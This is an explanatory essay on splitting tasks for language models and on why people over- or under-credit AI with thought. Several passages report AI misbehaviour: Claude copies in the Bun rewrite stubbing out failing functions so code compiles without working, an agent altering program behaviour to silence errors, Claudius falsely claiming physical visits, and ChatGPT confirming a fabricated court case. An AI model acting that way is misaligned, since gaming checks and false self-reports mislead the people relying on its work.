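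In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave a more pessimistic account of why familiar steps matter. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right. The researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step of the working. It was more likely to succeed when the same intermediate calculations had appeared in training. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching parts of a calculation to parts they had seen, without learning the general method.

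Some partly correct answers required only part of the calculation. For example, a model can get the last digit of 347 × 589, which is 3, by multiplying only 7 × 9 to get 63.

The study predates reasoning models and used no calculators, so it is out of date as evidence of what models can do. But it shows a limit of the advice to split tasks. GPT-3 had learned to write out small, familiar steps and still failed on larger problems, so small steps aren't enough if the model has to complete a long series of them unaided.

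### How errors add up and how voting helps

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that it gets 100 steps right in a row is:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

Now suppose a program asks for each step three times and takes the majority answer. A step succeeds if all three tries are right, or if two are right and one is wrong:

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997

The chance of getting all 100 steps right rises to 0.9997^100, or about 97%. Voting removes nearly all the failures without making the model's individual answers more accurate.

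Real errors aren't independent, because the same model reads the same words each time. If a complaint reads "I'm thrilled that my sofa arrived in only nine weeks", a model that misses the sarcasm once will probably miss it three times. Suppose half of the 1% error rate comes from steps the model gets wrong on every try, and the other half from random slips. Voting removes the random slips but not the repeated errors, so the chance of completing 100 steps correctly is only about 60%. Asking a different model may not help much, since models from different companies often get the same questions wrong.

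Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied voting to the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle that reasoning models had failed at ten disks. They used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, requested one move at a time from GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't write a long reasoning trace. Each request contained only the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model had to give the next move and the resulting position, and a program copied both into the next request.

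For each move, the program collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, there is only one wrong alternative, and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance that the right answer wins is:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, a wrong move wins the vote about once in a billion times, and the chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake is 99.9%. Without voting, that chance would be less than 1 in 10^455.

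Voting needs small pieces, because a model that gets 99% of moves right would complete a 500-move request correctly only about once in 150 tries. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of a reliable solution grows exponentially with the number of moves per request.

They also worked to reduce shared errors. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, and shorter ones about one time in a thousand, so the program discarded long answers and any in the wrong format. In an earlier test, two runs on the same 10,000 positions had no errors in common. One move in the full run still took 18 rounds of voting, but MAKER completed the puzzle without a mistake.

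MAKER tested whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can make one, because Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt. It was the strategy that models most often suggested themselves. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle. The method also depends on correct answers being identical, as moves in a puzzle are, but two good summaries of a letter will almost never match word for word.

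### From 200 complaints to a policy change

Suppose the manager of an online furniture shop has 200 customer complaints and wants to know which policy to change. About 90 concern late deliveries. Another 14 come from people who received damaged furniture and couldn't get a refund because they hadn't opened the box within the 48 hours the shop allows for reporting damage.

The manager could divide the complaints into ten batches of 20, ask the model to summarise each batch, have it combine the ten summaries into one, and then ask for a policy change. Each request is small and calls for a familiar kind of text. But the 14 complaints about the same problem, damage, are spread across the batches. Each batch contains only one or two of them, so every summary might leave them out as minor. The final summary would then be about late deliveries, and the model might recommend something generic, such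 as "clearer communication with customers".

A better split keeps track of individual complaints and includes a check after each step:

| Step | Who does it | Check before continuing |
|---|---|---|
| List the types of complaint in a sample of 40 | The model, then the manager edits the list | Try the list on 20 other complaints and revise it if several don't fit |
| Record the type of each complaint and copy the sentence that shows it | The model, one complaint at a time | A program confirms that the sentence is in the complaint, and a person reads 20 of the records |
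| Count the complaints of each type | An ordinary program | Every complaint appears in the count |
| Find the rule that causes one type of complaint | The model, given those complaints in full and the shop's current policy | A person looks for complaints that the rule doesn't explain |
| Draft a new rule | The model | Apply the old and new rules to the complaints and to some refunds the shop was right to refuse |

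The last check might reveal that the model's draft lets customers report damage "within 14 days of opening the box". This helps all 14 people, but it would also help someone who opens the box after 11 months. Changing the deadline to 30 days from delivery would fix this.

If 20 of the 200 records were wrong, a person who read 20 at random would find none of the errors about 11% of the time. For a decision that affects many customers, the manager should also read every record of the type the new rule concerns, which here means only 14 complaints.

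The better split improves on the poor one because each step receives the information it needs and someone can tell whether the result is right. It doesn't produce more familiar text. Nobody has written about this shop's 48-hour rule, whereas the web is full of summaries and recommendations. Racek also recommends making a model's output easy to check. In Racek's example, an agent converting a program to TypeScript began changing how the program ran to remove error messages. Telling it to ignore the errors left only simple changes, which were easy to verify.

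### How splitting goes wrong

Splitting a task can remove information that a step needs. A complaint that reads "Same problem as in March!" makes sense only alongside the customer's earlier letter. The pieces may also fail to fit together. If one step records the date a customer ordered a sofa and another uses it as the date the shop sent it, the average delivery time will be wrong even if each step is done perfectly.

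A bad plan is harder to notice. Suppose nearly all the damaged furniture came from one warehouse that packs it badly. No step in the table involves checking where an item was packed, so the model could do every step correctly and the shop would get a fairer refund rule but keep sending out broken furniture. Voting on each step wouldn't help, because no step is wrong.

Splitting a task can also waste effort if the model could do it whole. At 150 words each, the complaints come to 30,000 words, which many current models can read at once. A model that sees all of them might notice the warehouse on its own. *Make the Job Smaller* describes this as a tension between context and focus. *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (2024) cautions that smaller pieces aren't always better and recommends testing how far to combine them for each task. The manager could sort 30 complaints by hand,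 have the model do the same job both whole and in pieces, and compare the results.

### Tasks that take a person a day or more

The case for giving models larger pieces of a task has grown stronger. METR measures models by their 50% time horizon, the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time (Kwa, West et al., 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling about every 3.6 months.

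The exact numbers are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that length. If it were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, its chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours would be:

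0.5^(t/27)

It would then complete a one-hour task about 97.5% of the time and a four-hour task about 90% of the time. Dividing a 27-hour task into 27 one-hour pieces would help only if mistakes were found and corrected between pieces, before later work depended on them. Without those corrections, the chance of completing all 27 pieces would still be 0.975^27, or about 50%.

The tasks in this measure also have checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes weaker results on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing which of a shop's policies to change is closer to these tasks than to writing a program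 that must pass a test.

Large software projects show how people and models now divide work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated the 535,496 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, ran up to 64 copies of Claude at a time and estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year. Claude's work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices.

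Sumner split the rewrite into stages. He and Claude first wrote a guide that matched patterns in Zig with patterns in Rust, and tried it on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. Copies then worked through about 16,000 errors reported by the compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run. Finally, they fixed the code until it passed Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

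The pieces were much larger than MAKER's. An average file had about 370 lines, and a copy of Claude decided how to translate them. Sumner mostly designed the process, watched for problems and changed the instructions. When Sumner asked for every part of the program to compile, copies of Claude replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. This met the request but didn't make the program work, so Sumner tightened the reviewers' instructions.

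After the rewrite, the team found and fixed 19 faults that the old version didn't have. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but did something different. In one case, a line of Zig checked a result and also added a file to a list. Rust leaves the similar-looking line out of the finished program, so the file was never added. Translating a program is the kind of predictable task that Racek recommends, but here the familiar-looking translation was wrong.

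### Does its success show that models are only autocomplete?

Racek derives the advice from the idea that a model predicts tokens, but the other explanations for why small steps help don't depend on that idea. The advice's success therefore doesn't show that a model only predicts tokens. People also have limited working memory, learn facts in separate places and make occasional slips, so they do long multiplication on paper, follow checklists and ask a colleague to check their work. As a reader commented on *LLMs and computation complexity*, writing things down lets people work out more than they can in a single thought.

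Sceptics can reply that the resemblance is shallow. A chapter from the technical publisher Manning accepts that writing more text gives a model more computation, but denies that this is the same as human planning or having a world model. An improvement from extra steps doesn't prove that a model plans, but it isn't evidence against planning either, since architects plan and their drawings also improve with extra paper.

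The autocomplete view predicts that familiar steps should work better than unfamiliar ones of the same size. MAKER is evidence against a strong version of this view. Twenty disks can be arranged on three pegs in 3^20 ways, or about 3.5 billion, and very few of these positions can have appeared in any text. Yet GPT-4.1-mini's error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks increased. A model that can apply a stated rule to almost any list of numbers is doing what most people mean by following a rule, though a sceptic can say that this kind of task is familiar even when the numbers are new.

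A weaker version has better support. GPT-4 did much worse on rare ciphers and unlikely answers, and OpenAI's first reasoning model still showed a gap, though a smaller one. Familiarity affected how well those models did, so it is still worth checking unusual answers with extra care. The translated code suggests checking some familiar-looking answers just as carefully. An English speaker learning German can make the same kind of mistake by assuming that "Gift" means a present, when it means poison.

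## Why do people read thought into fluent text, and what does the mistake cost?

People can miss a fault in familiar-looking code even when they are looking for one. Fluent prose can be more misleading, because readers tend to assume both that it is correct and that a thinking author wrote it. Crediting a system with more thought, understanding or intention than the evidence supports is called over-attribution, and people were doing it decades before language models existed.

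### ELIZA

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program called ELIZA that held typed conversations. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explains that the program looked for a keyword in each message and applied a rule attached to it. One rule had two parts:

(0 YOU 0 ME)

(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

The first part matches any message that contains "you" and ends in "me", with any number of words where the zeros are. It splits "It seems that you hate me" into "it seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The second part puts the third piece into a stock sentence, so ELIZA replies "What makes you think I hate you". The same rule would turn "It seems that you glorp me" into "What makes you think I glorp you".

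Some of ELIZA's keywords outranked others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranks "I", so ELIZA asks who in particular the user is thinking of. When a message contained no keyword, the program typed something like "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark. It saved reworded copies of some messages containing "my" for this purpose. In the conversation Weizenbaum published, a young woman says early on that her boyfriend made her come to the session. Much later she says that her father is afraid of everybody, and when ELIZA asks what else comes to mind, she types "Bullies." ELIZA finds no keyword in that reply, so it prints a saved line asking whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come to the session. To a reader, the question looks like a therapist's insight about the two men.

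Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a psychotherapist because a therapist can act as if they know almost nothing without seeming ignorant. If you tell a psychiatrist about a long boat ride and they reply "Tell me about boats", you assume they have a reason for asking.

Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human, but gave no numbers. The best-known story is about his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months. After typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum later wrote that short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, 2024). But the story is better evidence that she became emotionally involved than that she believed anything false, since people also want privacy when they write a diary,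 and they don't think the diary understands them.

The project also found drafts showing that someone had tidied the famous conversation before publication. In a 1965 version, the woman says "He's right" when she agrees that she is unhappy; the published version has "It's true" instead. But *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that the recovered code, run with the published script, reproduced the program's side of the conversation except in two places. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) argue that ELIZA was more sophisticated engineering than popular accounts suggest, since it could run many scripts besides the therapist.

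The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later described the "ELIZA effect" as people's tendency to "read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols". Weizenbaum had hoped that explaining the program would stop people from doing this, because once they saw the rules, "its magic crumbles away". Knowing how a system works seems to help less than he hoped. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review which found that people attribute beliefs and goals to artificial systems even when they acknowledge that the systems have none, especially when the systems use language and respond to what people say.

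### Why readers imagine an author

In the paper that called language models stochastic parrots, Bender and colleagues proposed that people read thought into fluent text because of how they interpret language. Readers use both the words and a rough picture of the writer, including what the writer knows and wants, to work out what the words are meant to convey. They form this picture even when the writer is a stranger.

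Suppose a restaurant review says only "The soup was certainly warm." You conclude that the reviewer didn't enjoy it, because someone with something better to say would have said it. You inferred this from your picture of the reviewer, since the sentence is only about the soup's temperature. You would have drawn the same conclusion if a program had picked the sentence at random from a list.

Bender adds that chatbots strengthen this habit by taking turns in a conversation and calling themselves "I". Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, similarly writes that designers of companion apps use emotional language to make people respond as they would to a person.

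This is a good explanation of why a chatbot seems to have a mind, and it makes the impression poor evidence of one, since readers would have it either way. But it doesn't show that the impression is false, because we read a letter from a friend, who does have a mind, by the same process. Bender's further claim that there is no mind behind a model's text depends on the separate argument that a system can't learn meaning from text alone.

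Readers may also infer intelligence from fluent text, which is reasonable when a person wrote it. Suppose an expert on knee injuries can write a convincing paragraph about them 90% of the time, and someone who knows little about them can do so 10% of the time. If the writer is equally likely to be either, a convincing paragraph raises the chance that you are reading an expert from 50% to 90%. Now suppose a model writes a convincing paragraph for 99% of the questions it can answer correctly and 98% of those it can't. If it can answer half of the questions correctly, a convincing paragraph raises the chance that its answer is right from 50% to only 50.3%.

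A reader who relies on fluency will trust the model far too much, even if it gets many answers right. To tell the right answers from the wrong ones, the reader needs evidence that differs between them, such as a source that someone else can look up.

### What surveys and experiments have found

In a 2024 study, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 people in the United States about ChatGPT. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* reported the result under the headline "Most people say yes". As Shevlin describes the study, participants read a description of consciousness and gave a probability that ChatGPT has conscious experiences. About two-thirds gave an answer above zero. That group would include someone who put the chance at 2%, which most of us wouldn't call a yes, so the result shows only that most participants didn't rule out experience completely.

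In one survey, people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. Using it may have led them to this view, or people who already saw a mind in it may have enjoyed using it more, and the survey can't show which.

Shevlin reports on a later, more direct survey of more than 3,000 people in 70 countries, in which about a third said they had at some point believed that their chatbot was sentient or conscious. They seemed to respond less to statements of sympathy than to behaviour such as a gradual change of tone or an unprompted question that suggested curiosity. Arabic speakers were much more sceptical than average, and southern Europeans were more open to the idea.

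Other studies have looked at which features of a model's text lead people to see consciousness in it. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, people are more likely to see experience in a model that uses phrases like "I might be wrong", an emotional tone or references to its own past. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which apparent knowledge mattered less than self-reflection and emotion. People also responded differently to the same feature, with some seeing consciousness and others doubting it.

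Developers can make a chatbot add "I might be wrong" to every answer by changing one line of its instructions, without changing its abilities. The phrase is useful only if the chatbot writes it more often when its answer is wrong.

*Watching AI Think* (2026) varied the "thinking" text that a chatbot displayed before it replied. Participants discussed personal problems with the chatbot, some about habits and some about feelings. One group saw no thinking text, another saw text that emphasised emotional support, and a third saw text that emphasised expertise. The groups differed significantly in how much empathy and understanding they saw in the chatbot and how much they trusted it. Since written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, this text can change people's trust without giving them a good reason to change it.

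Someone can be sure that a chatbot feels nothing and still trust it too much. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) separates attributing experience to a model, such as emotions, from attributing intelligence, such as planning. *The Embodied Hijack* cites an experiment in which the two were related differently to trust in a model's advice.

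### What over-attribution costs

In 2023 two New York lawyers submitted a brief that cited six fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT. The case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. One lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real and got the reply that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

A lawyer who sees a well-formed citation from a human assistant can usually assume that someone found the case, because inventing one with a plausible court, date and page number takes about as much effort as looking one up and could end the assistant's career. That assumption fails with a language model, which can easily produce the correct form without finding a case. Asking ChatGPT to confirm the case meant relying on the same unreliable source again.

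Fluency can mislead people even when a human author did mean something. Bender and colleagues describe a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Translation software turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. A garbled translation might have made a reader suspicious, but this one was fluent, so nothing in it showed that the threat came from the software rather than the man.

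In the best-known case of someone attributing experience to a model, Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced in 2022 that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was conscious, and tried to get it a lawyer. Google fired him. The transcripts he published included LaMDA's statements that it was aware of its existence and sometimes felt happy or sad. Few if any experts agreed with him.

Shevlin explains that such statements are weak evidence because people constantly write about their inner lives, so a model trained on that writing will produce similar sentences whether or not it has an inner life. When a friend tells you they are sad, you have no similar way to explain their words without the sadness. LaMDA's statements are therefore not a reason to believe it was conscious, but this isn't evidence that it wasn't. The case also shows that technical knowledge doesn't protect people from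 the ELIZA effect.

Emotional reliance can do more serious harm. Companion apps such as Replika let people form friendships and romances with an artificial character. Shevlin cites reports linking such relationships to psychosis, suicide and attempted murder, often triggered or worsened by the person's belief that the chatbot had a mind. These cases don't show how common such harm is, and someone who is becoming psychotic may also be more likely to believe that a chatbot has a mind. People can also become strongly attached to ordinary assistants. Rob Burley, a television producer, wrote about an intense friendship with a copy of Claude called "Tom", which asked him to recognise its consciousness.

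Some people are attached to a chatbot without being mistaken about what it is, just as a reader can cry over a character in a novel without believing that the character exists. Shevlin calls such playful attributions of thought "ironic", and thinks many users are somewhere between irony and sincere belief, or don't know whether they are sincere. A warning that "this is only a program" is therefore likely to help someone with a false belief more than someone who is simply lonely.

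### The cost of dismissing a capable system

The opposite error is to credit a system with less than the evidence supports. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) argues that people are much less able to understand what is happening because they have been told that AI just predicts the next token, when that is only one stage of its training.

Suppose an office manager gives a language model access to the company's email and bank account, thinking that a program that only continues text can't do much damage. The software around the model turns some of its text into actions. If the model writes an instruction to pay £5,000 into the wrong account, the software sends the money, whether or not the words meant anything to the model. Even a system that experiences nothing can be dangerous if it plans badly, or if it plans well for someone with bad intentions.

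People who underrate models also miss useful help. Someone who saw a chatbot fail at a simple puzzle in 2023 may never have asked a newer one to look for mistakes in a contract. Such losses are hard to count because they leave no court record, so the shortage of famous cases is not good evidence that underrating models does less harm than over-attribution. If some systems did have experiences, treating them as if they had none could also harm them.

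Keller and Eisenmann trace many dismissals to two misconceptions. One is that a simple training objective can produce only simple processing, which is the redescription fallacy. The other is that a system either has a mental ability at a human level or doesn't have it at all, so a model that fails any task people can do must lack the ability completely. But people differ in these abilities too. If a man often misreads his colleagues' intentions, we conclude that he is worse than most at tracking what others think, not that he can't do it.

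### Does it matter whether a machine thinks as people do?

A related bias is to count a process as thinking only if it works as it does in people. The small network that does clock arithmetic adds by combining angles, which is not how people learn to add at school. But it would be odd to deny that it adds, since it correctly answers sums that weren't among its training examples.

But sometimes the process does matter. Shevlin's example is aphantasia, a condition in which people report little or no mental imagery. They can still tell whether two pictures show the same object from different angles, a task most people do by turning the object in their minds. They tend to be slower but more accurate. We say that they do the task without mental imagery, not with an unusual kind of it, because the term refers to a particular way of doing such tasks as well as to success at them.

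Shevlin calls concepts of this sort "deep" and contrasts them with "shallow" ones, such as belief, that depend less on what happens inside. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra compared asking whether a computer can think to asking whether a submarine can swim. In English, planes fly but submarines don't swim, because "swim" restricts how something moves much more than "fly" does, so the difference in wording teaches us nothing about submarines.

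"Understand" can be either kind of concept. Asha, who thinks a model understands a pun if it reliably grasps both readings, uses the word roughly as we use "fly". Tom, who requires the model to be amused, uses it more like "swim". Insisting on a human process is a bias when the question is what a system can do, but not when someone has a reason to care about the process itself, as a lonely person may when asking whether their companion really understands them.

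### When should we use mental language?

Bender thinks people should not describe models as if they had minds. On this view, a model that seems to reason may only be outputting likely words, one after another, which a person then interprets as reasoning. Keller and Eisenmann mention a 2023 editorial in *Nature Reviews Physics* that recommended editing such descriptions out of scientific papers. This is a good rule for a paper about how a model works, because "the model realised its mistake" can hide that nobody has checked what happened.

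The rule is harder to defend if its only basis is that we can describe a model without mental words. Shevlin points out that we can describe people that way too. Scientists can explain how nerve cells in the skin respond to heat and how the brain compares their signals, but explaining this mechanism doesn't show that nobody can tell whether a room is warm.

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, suggests treating a chatbot as playing a role. You can then say that the character is worried or wants to help, without claiming that anything in the machine is worried. This lets people use everyday psychology to predict what the chatbot will write. Shanahan doesn't claim that models have no mental states, but his approach is compatible with that view.

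Shevlin has two objections to the combined view. First, people find it hard to keep a companion at a distance when its makers have designed it to draw them in. Second, when an actor plays an angry man, the actor's intentions explain why the character shouts, but if nobody is behind a chatbot's character, something else has to explain why we can predict it so well.

A defender can answer that the model learned from text about people and that post-training then gave it a steady character. Shevlin accepts this for base models, whose output he compares to a game in which several people write a story and each sees only the end of the previous part. He finds it less convincing for assistants that take in new information, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. Training explains how an assistant came to behave this way but doesn't settle whether it has goals, just as a dog that was trained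 to sit may still want the biscuit.

The third approach is to accept mental language when it best explains what a system does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can predict a chess computer's moves without looking at its code, by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. He thought that a system has most of what it takes to have beliefs and desires if such predictions work reliably in many situations. Cappelen and Dever defend a stronger version for language models. They start from the observation that models answer questions, and argue that a system that answers questions knows things and therefore has beliefs. Shevlin prefers a weaker version, in which models may have states that resemble beliefs and desires in some ways and to some degree.

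ELIZA shows why the predictions have to work in many situations. You can predict some of its replies by assuming that it wants to hear about your family. But that assumption no longer predicts its replies when you ask ELIZA what it has learned about them.

### A vending machine manager in a blue blazer

Anthropic once assigned a copy of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, to run a vending machine business in its offices. Shevlin recounts that Claudius managed the accounts badly, claimed to have visited an address "in person", and said it would deliver goods to customers while wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie".

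Each of the three approaches describes the message about the blazer differently:

| Approach | Description of the message |
|---|---|
| Avoid mental language | The earlier messages about stock and customers made this sentence a likely output. |
| Treat it as role play | The model was playing a shopkeeper, and shopkeepers have clothes. |
| Accept mental language | Claudius intended to make the delivery and falsely believed that it could. |

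Anyone who believed the last description would wrongly have expected someone in a blazer to arrive. Shevlin notes that nothing Claudius could do corresponded to what it claimed about itself. The role-play description is more useful because it suggests that Claudius might also have described its journey to work if someone had asked. The first description may be true, but it would have been equally true of almost any other sentence Claudius produced, so it is little help in predicting the next one.

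Now suppose Claudius orders more cola whenever the machine runs low, orders from another supplier if the first is closed, and cancels the order when it is told the machine is about to be removed. "It wants to keep the machine stocked" predicts all three actions. Someone who rejects the word "wants" needs another description that predicts them equally well. Mental language can therefore be justified for one thing a system does and not for another.

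### Checks before crediting or denying understanding

Suppose an assistant has explained your tenancy agreement so clearly that you are inclined to say it understands the agreement. The agreement has an unusual rule. Notice lasts two full calendar months, and if it would end in December, the tenancy continues until 31 January. You could test the assistant by asking when you can leave if you give notice on 10 October. The two months are November and December, so the answer is 31 January. An assistant that answers 10 December has probably matched the question to ordinary agreements with two months' notice, and one that answers 31 December has missed the December exception.

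Weizenbaum wrote that the crucial test of understanding is the ability to draw valid conclusions from what one is told, rather than to keep a conversation going. If you mention that you are moving abroad on 5 January and later ask for help with a notice letter dated 10 October, an assistant that connects the two will warn you that you would owe rent for 26 days after you left. ELIZA could at most have repeated your remark about moving.

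It also helps to set aside anything in the answer that affects your trust without supporting the conclusion, such as apologies, friendly remarks and visible thinking. That leaves a date and the clause it comes from, which you can check in the agreement. Asking the assistant whether it is sure does not replace that check, as the lawyers in the Avianca case discovered.

If the date is wrong, the scan you uploaded may have left out the page with the December rule. Before you conclude that the assistant doesn't understand the agreement, you can paste in the clause and ask again, then ask about notice given in March and in July. If it gets those right but still misses the December rule, it has a specific weakness, and you would probably not say that a friend who made the same mistake couldn't read a contract.

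None of these checks can show whether the assistant experiences anything. A separate question to settle before connecting it to your email is what it could do with that access. It could send your landlord a notice letter with the wrong date whether or not it understands what a home is.
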